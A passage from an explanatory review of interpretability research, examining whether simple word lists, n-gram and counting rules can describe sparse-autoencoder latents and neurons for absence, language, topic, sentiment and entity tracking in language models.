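People also seem to find latents in later layers harder to describe. Kissane and colleagues inspected 30 latents in each layer of GPT-2 small and found a clear explanation for 97% of them in the first layer and 63% in the last. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide (82% to 99.9% and 44% to 80%), and the percentage goes up and down across the layers in between.

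Part of the difficulty may come from studying one head at a time. For *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues ran preliminary experiments on an 18-layer model, training units that could each draw on several heads in a layer. When they restricted each unit to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same accuracy. If GPT-2 small is similar, some of the latents that Friedman's group studied may be fragments of units spread over several heads. A fragment might have no short description even if the whole unit does.

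### Words that must be missing

One latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small fires on "com" when "://" came earlier, as it does at the end of many web addresses. It fires on an address at cnbc.com but is silent on one at twitter.com. Friedman and colleagues trace the difference to these scores:

| Key | V (effect on the latent) | A (attention from "com") |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| "twitter" | −0.007 | 0.097 |

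The negative effect of "twitter" is tiny. It suppresses the latent mainly by taking attention away from "://". To see how, suppose that both keys have an activation of 1 and that "://" normally gets 0.8 of the attention, with the rest going to tokens that contribute nothing. The sum inside the formula is 0.8 × 0.119, or about 0.095. If "twitter" takes 0.5 and leaves "://" with 0.4, the sum falls to 0.4 × 0.119 − 0.5 × 0.007, or about 0.044. Less than a tenth of that drop comes from the negative score. (The attention shares are invented. The real ones also depend on how active the latents are.)

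The rule suppresses this latent if "twitter" occurs anywhere earlier, so a passage that mentions "twitter" and then links to another site could also suppress it. The natural label "web addresses except Twitter's" is therefore not quite accurate.

Researchers are unlikely to discover an absence rule from the texts on which a latent fires most strongly, because nothing in those texts indicates the missing word. N2G has the same problem, since a graph built from ordinary web addresses would predict a firing at twitter.com and lose precision. The skip-gram test would mostly miss this error because its silent examples are random passages, few of which contain a web address. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that randomly chosen silent examples favour recall over precision for this reason.

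To measure how common absence rules are, they took each latent's best skip-gram pair and looked for a distractor, meaning another key that attracts more attention from the same query and has a negative V. According to the abstract, over a quarter of first-layer latents have absence rules, while the introduction says that over a third of those with skip-gram rules have distractors. Both statements would hold if the true figure were above a third. The results section reports distractors for a majority of skip-gram latents, presumably across all layers, and the appendix shows the share rising in higher layers. They also report that 5% to 25% of the texts containing a skip-gram pattern contain the distractor too.

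The figures for latents probably overstate how much absence matters. Any of the 24,576 input latents can qualify as a distractor, even with a V as close to zero as that of "twitter", so finding at least one is fairly easy. The count also depends only on the model's weights, and a distractor that rarely occurs near the pattern will rarely have any effect. But distractors do have some effect on real text, since average activations were lower in texts that contained one. In the first layer, activation also fell further as Friedman and colleagues added more copies of the distracting word at the start of a text, although adding any words might cause part of this fall, since every token takes some attention.

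### Counting words

Another first-layer latent becomes more active as the word "games" accumulates. These are four of the texts on which Friedman and colleagues found it most active:

| Subject of the text | Occurrences of "games" | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| People who play video games | 4 | 0.79 |
| Bugs in old computer games | 3 | 0.63 |
| Games for smartwatches | 2 | 0.58 |
| Results of a sports team | 2 | 0.51 |

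The latent activates on both video games and sports fixtures, with no obvious difference between them. Four texts chosen for their high activations can't establish an exact relationship, and Friedman and colleagues report only a few counting rules. But the pattern is what one would expect from an attention head that spreads its weight over every copy of a word.

Such a head can count by dividing its attention between copies of a word and the marker at the beginning of the text. If the marker has four times the weight of a single "games" and other tokens have none, then n copies of the word receive n/(n + 4) of the attention. That comes to 0.33 for two copies, 0.43 for three and 0.50 for four, so the activation rises with each copy but by less each time. A head can also compare two counts. In a construction that Friedman and colleagues cite from earlier work, opening and closing brackets shift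 the output in opposite directions, and the result shows whether they balance.

A shallow tree that tests individual positions does very badly on this kind of unit. Suppose it has to decide whether "games" occurs at least three times in a text of 64 tokens, and each test checks whether the token at a given position is "games". In the worst case, the first 63 tests find the word exactly twice, so the answer depends on the last position and the tree needs all 64 tests. The tree also needs at least 41,664 end points, because a "yes" requires three confirmed occurrences and each possible set of three positions needs its own end point. A four-level tree has at most 16. If the tree can instead test whether the count of "games" is at least three, it needs only that one test.

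The same applies to absence. A tree that checks one position at a time may need 63 tests to confirm that "twitter" is missing from the 63 tokens before "com", while a tree that can test whether "twitter" occurs anywhere earlier needs only one.

### Giving the rules more to work with

Whether a short rule can describe these units therefore depends on which tests the rule may use. If it may check whether tokens are equal, search all the earlier text and count, then each unit in this section has a simple description. The units depend on comparisons between tokens or on text far back, but nothing suggests that they represent an idea. The "games" latent activates regardless of which sense of the word is meant, and the "board" latent does not activate in a sentence where the meaning alone would predict "board".

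Adding tests to the vocabulary to suit a particular unit can make the rule trivial. If "this latent is firing" were an allowed test, every unit would have a perfect one-line rule. A person therefore has to be able to define and compute each test without looking at the unit, as with a word count, and the rule has to work on text that wasn't used to choose the tests.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, went a long way in this direction by allowing any Python program. They gave a language model a summary of where an attention head attended in a set of simple stories and asked it to write a program to predict the head's attention from the text alone. The programs could use standard tools for analysing grammar, and the language model had one chance to revise its best attempt. Writing programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

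They scored each program by dividing the overlap between the predicted and real attention weights by their union:

IoU = Σ min(predicted, real) / Σ max(predicted, real)

On new stories, the best available program for each head averaged 69% in GPT-2 small, 74% in the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama and 79% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Later layers of GPT-2 were generally easier to fit than earlier ones, the reverse of the pattern for N2G graphs and skip-gram rules. The comparison is loose because these programs predict where a head attends, not when a latent fires. Still, the result is another reason to doubt that falling scores are a sign of meaning.

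These scores are less impressive than they look, since many heads in GPT-2 attend mostly to the first token of the text. If a head puts 80% of its attention there and 20% on the previous token, a program that always predicts the first token gets an overlap of 0.8 and a union of 1.2. Its score is 67%, close to the GPT-2 average, even though it misses the head's attention to the previous token. The best program for a head was usually written for a different head. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general, but choosing from a large pool also makes a good fit more likely.

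A stricter test replaces the heads' own attention with the programs. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. In TinyLlama, deleting those heads did about as much damage, so the programs may have replaced heads that hardly mattered. In GPT-2 and the Llama model, the programs did less damage than deletion at every replacement level Hayes and colleagues tried, which suggests that at least some of the programs captured attention patterns the models use.

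## The language and topic of a document

The "games" latent counts occurrences of one word. Other units stay active through most of any document in a certain language or on a certain subject, whatever words it contains.

### A neuron for German

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for neurons that respond to a document's language or topic in seven open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their method, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier to predict a property of a text from the activations of only k neurons. With k = 1, this means finding the single neuron that best separates, say, French from other languages. They averaged each neuron's activation over whole texts to find candidates, then checked the best ones token by token, since a neuron that fires only on French nouns would also have a high average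 in French. They found neurons for French, for the programming language Go and for US patent documents.

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied a neuron for German, neuron 669 in layer 3 of the Pythia model with 70 million parameters. For every neuron in the model, they collected 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English text from the European Parliament, and fitted the threshold that best separated the two languages. Neuron 669 reached an F1 of 0.97 on held-out activations.

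That score only compares German with English, so it doesn't show whether the neuron also activates on Dutch or Danish. Such a comparison can be misleading. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, even though titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the other text to lower the score.

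To find out how much the model uses the German neuron, Quirke and colleagues fixed it at its average value on English text. The model's loss on German text, which is the average of −log(probability of the correct next token), rose by more than 10%. If the loss had been 3, a 10% rise would multiply the typical probability of the correct token by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74. This is a large effect for one neuron out of about 12,000. Gurnee and colleagues found that setting one neuron to zero in the same model raised the loss on French text by 8%. In the largest model they studied, which has 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons, the rise was only 0.2%, perhaps because other units carry the same information.

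### What later neurons do with it

The German neuron can affect the output directly, by changing token probabilities, or indirectly, through later layers that respond to it. Quirke and colleagues separated these effects with two pairs of runs. To measure the direct effect, they ran the model normally and stored the values of all later layers, then ran it again with the neuron ablated and the later layers held at the stored values. Only the direct route could then change the output. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron intact and gave the later layers the values from an ablated run.

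The German neuron affects the model's predictions both directly and indirectly. Directly, it raises the probability of common German tokens and leaves common English ones almost unchanged. Indirectly, it enables later neurons that detect the beginning of a common German sequence and predict how it continues, which they do only while the German neuron is active. Quirke and colleagues call this arrangement a contextual n-gram circuit.

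An n-gram rule would only partly describe such a later neuron. It could list the right fragments, but it would also predict firing when those fragments appear in English text, because it can't determine the state of the German neuron from the fragments alone.

It isn't clear how much of the model's German works like this. Quirke and colleagues selected their 189 trigrams (sequences of three tokens) because ablating the neuron badly hurt the prediction and the indirect effect was larger than the direct one. They say the result doesn't extend to all n-grams.

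### How the circuit formed

Pythia's developers saved numbered copies of each model, called checkpoints, during training. Quirke and colleagues used these to follow the circuit's development, and found that its parts came first:

| Checkpoint | State of the circuit |
|---|---|
| About 10 | The model learns to predict almost all the trigrams, and many neurons begin to separate German from English |
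| 13 | Neuron 669 separates the languages with an F1 of 0.90 |
| 20 | Ablating it raises the loss on German text by only 0.4% |
| 30 | Its F1 reaches 0.97, but the trigrams have barely begun to depend on it |
| 100 | Ablating it raises the loss on German text by more than 10% |

By the end of training, ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on the trigrams, even though the model had hardly improved at predicting them since checkpoint 10. The model had slowly come to depend on an existing neuron for a skill it already had.

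Quirke and colleagues speculate that the circuit reduces interference. A model has to recognise far more n-grams than it has neurons, so many n-grams share neurons, and unrelated text can partly activate those neurons. Requiring German text would prevent some of these false activations. The flat loss curve doesn't directly support this explanation.

A neuron can track the language of a text accurately even when the model makes almost no use of it. Across the same checkpoints, 229 neurons separated German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most had lost this ability by checkpoint 15, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect at any stage.

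### A list of German words

Suppose a mixture of text contains 200 German and 800 English tokens, and a neuron fires on all the German tokens and none of the English ones. Of the German tokens, 120 are common words such as "und" and "nicht", and 40 are rarer words or word fragments that English doesn't use. The other 40 are names, numbers, punctuation marks and words like "in" and "war" that could belong to either language. Of the English tokens, 160 could also belong to either language.

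| Tokens on the list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common German words | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| All distinctively German tokens | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| These and the shared tokens | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The first list produces no false alarms but misses two-fifths of the firings. A longer list catches half of the missed firings. No list can catch the rest reliably, because a comma is the same token in both languages, and adding it to the list produces more false alarms than correct firings.

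A rule can classify most shared tokens with a little context. It could count a shared token as German if any of the previous five tokens is distinctively German. If a fifth of tokens were shared and they fell at random, all five would be shared only about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵). In practice, shared tokens cluster in lists of speakers or tables of figures, where the rule would need to look further back. So a list of single tokens may fail to reproduce a unit for language even when a short stretch of context would usually be enough. N2G would still struggle because it matches context tokens at fixed distances.

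Some language-model neurons respond differently to the same token depending on its context. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that activates on it only in Go code.

### Pets and patents

Fewer words identify a topic than identify a language, so a unit for a topic usually has to use tokens from further back. Kissane's group describes a topic unit in the same small model as the "board" latent. It fires in text about pets and raises the probability of words such as "dog" and "canine".

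The pet feature's inputs are fairly easy to trace because, like the attention latents in GPT-2 small, it sums contributions from earlier tokens. Kissane and colleagues added up the contributions from a handmade list of pet words, including "dog", "pet" and "veterinary". The total explained most of the variance in the feature's activation, and over 90% of the variance where the activation was above 2. The attention head that contributes the most attends to earlier pet words and copies information from them.

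The researchers don't report how many tokens after the pet words the latent fires. Their proxy for it flags every token after the first pet word, and they note that latents of this kind often stay active for almost the entire text. Another latent in the same layer marks questions that begin with "Which". Its proxy, by contrast, covers at most ten tokens after "Which" and stops at punctuation.

The proxy flags nearly every token on which the pets latent fires strongly, but it may also flag tokens on which the latent doesn't fire. If a novel mentions a dog once, the proxy flags the rest of the book, while the latent presumably stops firing before the end. Still, the result weakens the case for calling this latent abstract. The latent fires on tokens that have nothing to do with pets, but a skip-gram rule that pairs a list of pet words with any later token describes it well.

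The neuron for patent documents is a less obvious case because it responds to a genre. Patents repeat a small set of legal phrases, and a list of those might identify them. A list of topic words would not, since patents cover every technical subject. As with the language neurons, ablating the patent neuron worsens the model's predictions in patents and barely affects them in other text.

### Swapping the earlier text

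A more direct way to measure range is to hold the last few tokens fixed and change what comes before them. Take an ending such as "(Paris, 2009)", which looks the same in German and English. Put it after a German passage and after an English passage with the same number of tokens, so that position can't explain any difference. If the ending is k tokens long, the effect of the earlier text on a unit is

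D(k) = activation after the German passage − activation after the English passage

where both activations come from the last token of the ending. Any rule that reads only the last k tokens predicts D(k) = 0. Lengthening the ending shows how quickly the influence of the earlier text fades.

In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model. To identify latents for each of ten languages, they subtracted a latent's average activation in the other nine languages from its average in that language. They then had GPT-4o write sentences that end in a noun, and replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages.

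On their own, French and Korean nouns hardly activated the Spanish latents. They did activate them when they followed the beginning of a Spanish sentence, though less than Spanish nouns did in the same place. The Spanish words also made the French and Korean latents less active on nouns in their own languages. Both effects were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French than for Korean. Deng and colleagues suggest that the effects were larger for French because it is similar to Spanish. Korean script may also matter, because it identifies the language whatever comes before it.

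The experiment shows that the latents respond to more than the current token, but not how far back the relevant context extends. It compares a noun after a sentence with a noun alone, so the token just before the noun changes along with the rest of the context. It also used only five sentences per language. Comparing texts that share a longer ending would separate the influence of the previous word from that of the previous paragraph.

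### Would a word count do as well?

Even a large D(k) would show only range. A unit could pass the test by counting typical words over the last hundred tokens, much as the "games" latent does with one word. A simple version of such a count is

C = Σ log( p(w | German) / p(w | English) )

where w runs over the last hundred tokens and each p is the frequency of a word in that language. If "und" and "nicht" are each 100 times as frequent in German as in English, seeing both already puts the odds at 10,000 to 1. The sum ignores word order, grammar and meaning.

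Some of the evidence fits a count of nearby clues fairly well. Quirke and colleagues tested their trigrams after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German ones, so a string of common words without grammar or meaning was apparently enough context for the circuit. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that the French neuron also fires on French names in text that isn't French, and that many of the neurons for programming languages stop firing in comments, which are usually ordinary English. Both observations make sense if the neurons add up clues from nearby tokens, but not if they represent the language of the whole document.

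*Qwen-Scope* (2026) has contrary evidence from an error in which a model switches to Chinese in the middle of an answer. In five models, the value of the latent for Chinese rose gradually over the tokens before the first Chinese one and peaked at the switch, whereas a count of Chinese words would have stayed at zero until then. Subtracting the latent's direction just before the switch made the error less frequent, while subtracting the direction for an irrelevant language had almost no effect. But the values are averages taken before the autoencoder applied its cutoff, so the latent may not have been firing. The values may also reflect which word is coming next more than the language of the text so far.

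A fair comparison would fit a word count to a unit and then test both on texts where the count and the topic disagree. For example, "It chewed my slipper and slept by the door" is about a pet but has no obvious pet word, while a paragraph about hot dogs and pet theories has several pet words but is not about pets. Kissane's proxy is the closest to such a baseline in these studies, and it does well, but only on ordinary text where the words match the topic.

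### Autoencoders that look for slow changes

An ordinary sparse autoencoder treats each token separately, so its training doesn't specifically reward a latent for staying active through a paragraph. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) add such a reward in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They reserve 20% of the latents for information that should change slowly and train them to reconstruct the model's state as well as they can on their own. The other 80% reconstruct what the first group misses.

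An extra training penalty applies only to the slow group. For text i in a batch, half of it is

−log( exp(s(zᵢ(t), zᵢ(t−1))) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ(t), zⱼ(t−1))) )

where zᵢ(t) is the list of slow activations at token t of text i, s is cosine similarity, and j runs over all texts in the batch. The other half compares the texts in the opposite direction. The penalty is small when neighbouring tokens have similar activations and tokens from different texts don't. With two texts, similarities of 0.9 to the text's own previous token and 0.1 to the other text's give 0.37, while 0.9 to both gives 0.69. The comparison with other texts matters because a latent that never changed would otherwise be ideal.

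Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 latents on Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B. To measure smoothness, they divided each latent's largest jump between adjacent tokens by the change in the model's state. In Gemma, the average was 0.10 for the slow group and 0.15 for the rest. In an autoencoder with the same 20/80 split but no penalty, the corresponding averages were 0.15 and 0.12. Both autoencoders explained 75% of the variance.

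Smoother latents are expected because the training encouraged them. Stronger evidence comes from probes using a few latents, which identified the subject of an exam question, such as European history, more accurately than probes using ordinary autoencoders. The slow group did this without any subject labels in training. In Gemma, its latents include one automatically labeled "Worship and spiritual practices", which is active on the Bhagavad Gita, and another labeled "Historical literature and academic writing", which is active on the Wikipedia article about *Animal Farm*.

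A variation on the training suggests that latents that change slowly across a text are not always abstract. Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one from up to about 25 tokens back, instead of always using its immediate neighbour. In Pythia, probes became better at telling which individual question a token came from (by 0.11) but slightly worse at telling the question's subject (by 0.02). The longer range made the latents better at recognising a particular passage, which they could do from its specific words.

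In an experiment similar to the swapped-text test, Bhalla's group joined a biology question, a letter by Darwin, the *Animal Farm* article and a mathematics problem into one text. The most active slow latents mostly changed where one passage ended and the next began, but some kept firing in later, unrelated passages. Earlier text seems to have kept these latents active after it stopped being relevant, although only a second run with different text in front could confirm this.

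Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each latent learn its own speed. If a(t) is the latent's ordinary activation at token t, the value that the autoencoder uses is

h(t) = λ h(t−1) + (1 − λ) a(t)

with λ between 0 and 0.999. At λ = 0.5, a firing five tokens ago counts for 3% as much as one now. At λ = 0.99, a firing a hundred tokens ago still counts for 37%. Most latents learned to be fast, with a small tail of slow ones. A probe on the slowest latents, chosen without labels, predicted the current subject nearly as well as one on latents chosen for that purpose.

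The slow latent h(t) is (1 − λ) × Σ λ^(t−s) a(s), summed over all tokens s up to t. If a(s) is the activation of a word detector, h(t) is exactly a word count that gives older words less weight. It may be more than a word count, because a(s) comes from a state that already reflects the preceding text, but predicting the document's subject well doesn't show that it is.

Luo and colleagues also found persistence in ordinary autoencoders. After a latent fired, the model's state stayed closer than usual to the latent's direction for some time, and this lasted longer in real documents than in control texts made of sentences from different documents. Persistence therefore depends on the document, but it could reflect either meaning or vocabulary, since mixing sentences from different documents also stops the words a document uses often from recurring.

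Other researchers doubt that slowness is the right thing to look for. *Beyond Token Scale* notes that temporal autoencoders still learn to reproduce the state at each individual token, even if neighbouring activations have to be similar. *Priors in Time* (2025) separates the part of the state that earlier text predicts from the part that is new at each token, without requiring the predictable part to be smooth. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that latents for concepts often fire at scattered positions across a text, so a penalty on change could discourage the latents it is meant to find. The paper instead trains on the average state over a whole span of text. This removes the need for smoothness, but averaging also discards the order of the states, which makes the result more like a word count.

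## Sentiment

Word counts also predict sentiment well, that is, whether a text is positive or negative about its subject. This is more surprising than their success with topics, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning without changing any other word.

### One unit in a model of Amazon reviews

The best-known sentiment unit comes from a model older than GPT. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network has no attention. It reads one byte at a time, and everything it retains from earlier text must fit in a fixed set of 4,096 units, which it updates at every step. The training used no labels showing which reviews were positive.

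They then trained a simple classifier to predict sentiment from the 4,096 units and found that it relied almost entirely on one of them. After the last character of an IMDB film review, this unit's value tends to lie in one of two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones. A threshold between the clusters gives the correct label for 92.30% of the test reviews. Using all 4,096 units raises that only to 92.88%.

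The unit's value also changes within a review. Radford and colleagues plotted it for six reviews, chosen at random from 100 with strong contrasts, and described it as a running estimate of local sentiment.

Fixing the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated reviews mostly changed the sentiment of the text to match, so the unit also affects the network's output. The reviews included "Best hammock ever!" at 1 and, at −1, a complaint about a blank package that was "A waste of time and money". Some negative reviews still contained praise, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

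### The label of a review and the value at each token

The same paper lists an accuracy of 91.87% on the IMDB reviews for an n-gram classifier that uses sequences of up to three words, only 0.43 percentage points below the sentiment unit. Like the word count for German, a classifier of this type adds up a weight for each item in the text, but it learns the weights from labelled reviews. It labels a review positive if the total is positive.

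Similar accuracy doesn't show that the unit is just a sum of this kind, because the two may not even give the same labels. The unit is wrong on 7.70% of reviews and the classifier on 8.13%, so they would disagree on 15.8% of reviews if they were never wrong about the same one.

A token rule can recover a document's label without recovering a sentiment unit's value at each token. Suppose a review has 30 words of complaint followed by 70 words of praise, and the rule adds −1 for each word of complaint and +1 for each word of praise. The running total falls to −30 and doesn't get back to zero until word 60, while a unit that tracks local sentiment turns positive soon after word 30. Both end up positive and give the review the same label, but they have opposite signs for almost 30 words in the middle.

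Testing whether an n-gram rule could reproduce the sentiment unit would require fitting the rule to the unit's values instead of the review labels, which Radford and colleagues didn't do. A word count that gives older words less weight, like the slow latents in persistent autoencoders, might do quite well. On longer Yelp reviews, a classifier using the 500,000 most frequent n-grams of up to five words beat the network's full set of units, 95.64% to 95.22%. Radford and colleagues suggest that the network concentrates on the last few sentences of a long review. This would make its labels less accurate, but it is what one would expect of a running local estimate.

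In short texts, word lists can describe sentiment features more directly. *UNMASK* (2026) gives rules for ten features of a classifier for film-review sentences, which average 19 tokens. Most of the rules check whether the text contains any word from a short list, such as "worst", "cheap" and "lazy". The rule for one negative feature looks for phrases instead, including "not enough" and "less than", so it would also match "nothing less than brilliant". Like the n-gram classifier, these rules give one answer for the whole text.

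### Finding a direction for sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment unit in GPT-2 and Pythia. Their unit is a direction in the model's internal state, and they found it with template reviews of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it." The simplest of their five methods subtracts the average state at negative adjectives from the average state at positive ones. If d is the resulting direction and x(t) is the state at token t, the unit's activation is

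s(t) = x(t) · d / |d|

which is positive for praise and negative for complaints, once the average is set to zero. Another method sorts the states into two clusters without using labels. The most elaborate one, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the direction along which swapping values between a positive and a negative review changes the model's prediction most. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with each other, and at most 0.02 with a random direction.

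A direction found from adjectives might only detect emotive adjectives. To test it on natural text, Tigges and colleagues swapped its value between positive and negative phrases from real film reviews. In the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, swapping the DAS direction's value reversed the model's prediction in 53.5% of cases, compared with 12% to 17% for the other four directions. The swaps worked best in the middle layers, which suggests that the direction represents more than the sentiment of individual words. However, the 53.5% result depends on DAS, which Tigges and colleagues warn can overfit.

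One direction also leaves out much of the difference between a positive and a negative text. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared positive and negative accounts of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation, in eight styles that varied the tone or the intended audience. For Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, they computed a shared direction by averaging the difference between the models' representations of the two versions over 155 of the events. On held-out events, the average differences for the tone styles and for the audience styles both pointed in nearly the same direction. But the shared direction typically accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of an individual difference. Some of the rest must come from incidental wording, but part of it varied systematically with tone and audience,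 and even a perfect rule for the shared direction would miss that part.

### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges and colleagues then found a pattern they call the summarization motif. The model keeps sentiment at emotive words, but it also gathers the sentiment of a clause at neutral tokens that follow, such as commas, full stops and some nouns, and later attention heads read it from there.

They measured its importance in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using film-review sentences that contained at least one comma and that the model had labelled correctly. Accuracy therefore started at 100%, and guessing would give 50%. They removed the part of the state along the DAS direction, either everywhere or only at commas, and recorded the fall in accuracy and in the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers.

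| Ablation | Accuracy afterwards | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions at every token | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| Sentiment direction at every token | 62% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction at commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Whole state at commas, replaced by the average comma | 81% | 17% |

Ablating the sentiment direction everywhere removes 38 of the 50 points above guessing, and ablating it only at commas removes 18. Replacing the whole state at each comma does hardly any more damage than ablating the direction there, so sentiment seems to be most of what the commas contribute to this task.

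A second experiment used stories such as "Carl hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible. Jack loves parties, …" and had the model predict whether Jack feels excited or nervous about a gala. Swapping the values at the commas for those from a story with the opposite preferences reduced the logit difference by 37%. Swapping the values at the words before the commas, with the commas left unchanged, reduced it by 38%. In a version with full stops, the summaries at the full stops mattered more when more irrelevant text followed each preference. With no irrelevant text, swapping the values at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping those at the words before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens, it had 1.15 times the effect.

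A rule based only on the current token can't reproduce this because it must predict the same activation for every comma, as with commas in German and English text. Suppose half the commas follow praise and have an activation of 1, while the other half follow complaints and have an activation of −1. The best single prediction is 0, which explains none of the variation. The ablation shows that the model uses this variation, though it might look like noise to someone who looked only at the token.

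Still, the commas don't show that the direction follows the meaning of a clause. In "Carl hates parties," the emotive word is only two tokens before the comma, so a rule with a window of five tokens would find it. And punctuation may not be special, since sentiment might accumulate at any later token. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), which examined how much models depend on full stops and question marks, also leaves other tokens to future work.

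### "Not the disaster I had feared"

Negation shows more clearly that a sentence's meaning can differ from that of its emotive words. For example, a review might begin "The film was not the disaster I had feared," where each word and the comma count as one token. A word list scores "disaster" and "feared" as −1 and everything else as 0. A five-token rule adds up the scores of the current token and the five before it, and reverses the sign of the total if "not" is among them. A clause-level reading follows what the sentence says about the film.

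| Current token | Word list | Five-token rule | Clause-level reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "disaster" | −1 | +1 | Mildly positive |
| "feared" | −1 | +2 | Mildly positive |
| "," | 0 | −2 | Mildly positive |

The word list gives the wrong sign at both emotive words and nothing at the comma. The five-token rule is right until the comma, where "not" drops out of its window and leaves "the disaster I had feared". Allowing six earlier tokens would fix this, but a longer window doesn't handle "The film was not only the disaster I had feared, but also an hour too long." The emotive words are the same, but "not" no longer reverses them. The rule could make an exception for "not only", but it would then need exceptions for other phrases too.

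Tigges and colleagues tested 27 simpler negations, including "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it". The sentiment activation at the negated word switched from positive to negative, or the reverse, between the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small in 78% to 100% of them, depending on how they found the sentiment direction. So the direction doesn't only follow emotive words. But in these two examples the negation comes directly before the word it reverses, so a list of two-word phrases would also get them right.

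Some of the neurons that feed the sentiment direction look much like a list of short token rules. One in layer 3 activates on "hesitate" after a negation, and one in layer 6 activates strongly on "but" after "not bad". An attention head in layer 1 attends from "hesitate" back to "not" in "I would not hesitate", but doesn't attend to "always" in "I would always hesitate". The direction may therefore handle negation partly through units that n-gram rules describe well. If so, it could be a combination of many short rules, though too complicated for any one of them to describe.

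### Sarcasm and scenes without emotive words

Sarcasm can reverse the sentiment of a sentence without a word like "not" for a rule to detect. One could test a sentiment direction by putting the same compliment in a sincere and a sarcastic context. A rule based only on the compliment's words would predict the same value in both. But a change in the direction's value wouldn't always show that the model had recognised the sarcasm, because some directions track what text is likely to come next.

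Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Emo-H2A*, use a direction of this kind to control a robot's face as a model writes. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final state h by a vector for that token. Liu and colleagues averaged these vectors over 50 positive words and over 50 negative ones, and subtracted:

h · (average positive vector − average negative vector) = average score of positive words − average score of negative words

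Apart from some rescaling, their direction therefore measures whether the model assigns higher probability to positive or negative words as the next token. After a sarcastic compliment, this measure could fall because a complaint is likely to follow, regardless of how the model represents the compliment.

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tests emotion detection without emotive words. It uses 96 short scenes that imply an emotion through the situation alone, such as a table set for two beside a photo and a small urn, and 96 neutral texts on the same topics. Linear classifiers trained on the internal states of six Llama and Gemma models scored every emotional scene higher than every neutral text. Elaborate neutral stories with similar sensory detail scored close to zero, so the classifiers weren't just detecting vivid writing. Scores for telling eight emotions apart were 1% to 7% lower than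 on texts with emotion words, and the drop was largest in the smallest models.

Keeman concludes that the models don't rely on keywords. The results rule out complete dependence on words like "devastated", but they are weaker evidence about sentiment than the perfect score suggests. Joy and grief both count as emotional, so the easier task doesn't require the model to distinguish positive from negative. The classifiers also use the whole internal state, so their success doesn't show that any single unit tracks the meaning.

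Ordinary words can also reveal an emotion. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) applied VADER, a standard sentiment word list with added rules, to texts written without emotion words. VADER still reacted to words such as "death", "died" and "violations", although its scores didn't match the texts' intended emotions. A word-count classifier trained on the scenes might do better, and would be a stricter baseline than the fixed lists of 20 to 25 terms per emotion that Keeman used. The models already separate emotional and neutral texts perfectly in early layers, where a token's state contains little information from its context, so individual words like "urn" may account for much of the separation.

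## Keeping track of who has what

Word lists and word counts fail more completely when a text describes several things at once. "Ann has the key and Tom has the map" and "Tom has the key and Ann has the map" contain the same words, but a different person has the key in each. To answer correctly who has the key, a model has to represent which name goes with which object. Researchers call this binding, or entity tracking when the facts can change as the text goes on.

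### One ending, many answers

In the text "The apple is in box A, the pear is in box B. The apple is moved to box C. Box C contains …", the next noun should be "apple". If the pear is moved instead, the next noun should be "pear", although the last three words are the same. A rule limited to those three words therefore can't reproduce a unit that makes "apple" more likely only when it is the right answer.

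A longer window helps little if the rule has to list literal texts. Suppose there are n objects and b boxes, a box can hold several objects, and each of m moves puts one object into a different box. The number of possible histories is

bⁿ × (n × (b − 1))^m

The example has two objects, three boxes and one move, which gives 3² × 4 = 36 histories. Seven objects, seven boxes and three moves give about 61 billion, not counting variations in the nouns, labels or wording of the moves.

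A much shorter list, with one pattern for each pair of object and box, gets this example right by predicting the object in the latest statement that mentions the queried box. But it fails on box A, where it would still predict the apple. A rule that is always correct has to use variables, like the rule for repeated sequences. It has to record each object's latest box, update the record at every move, and look up the queried box at the end.

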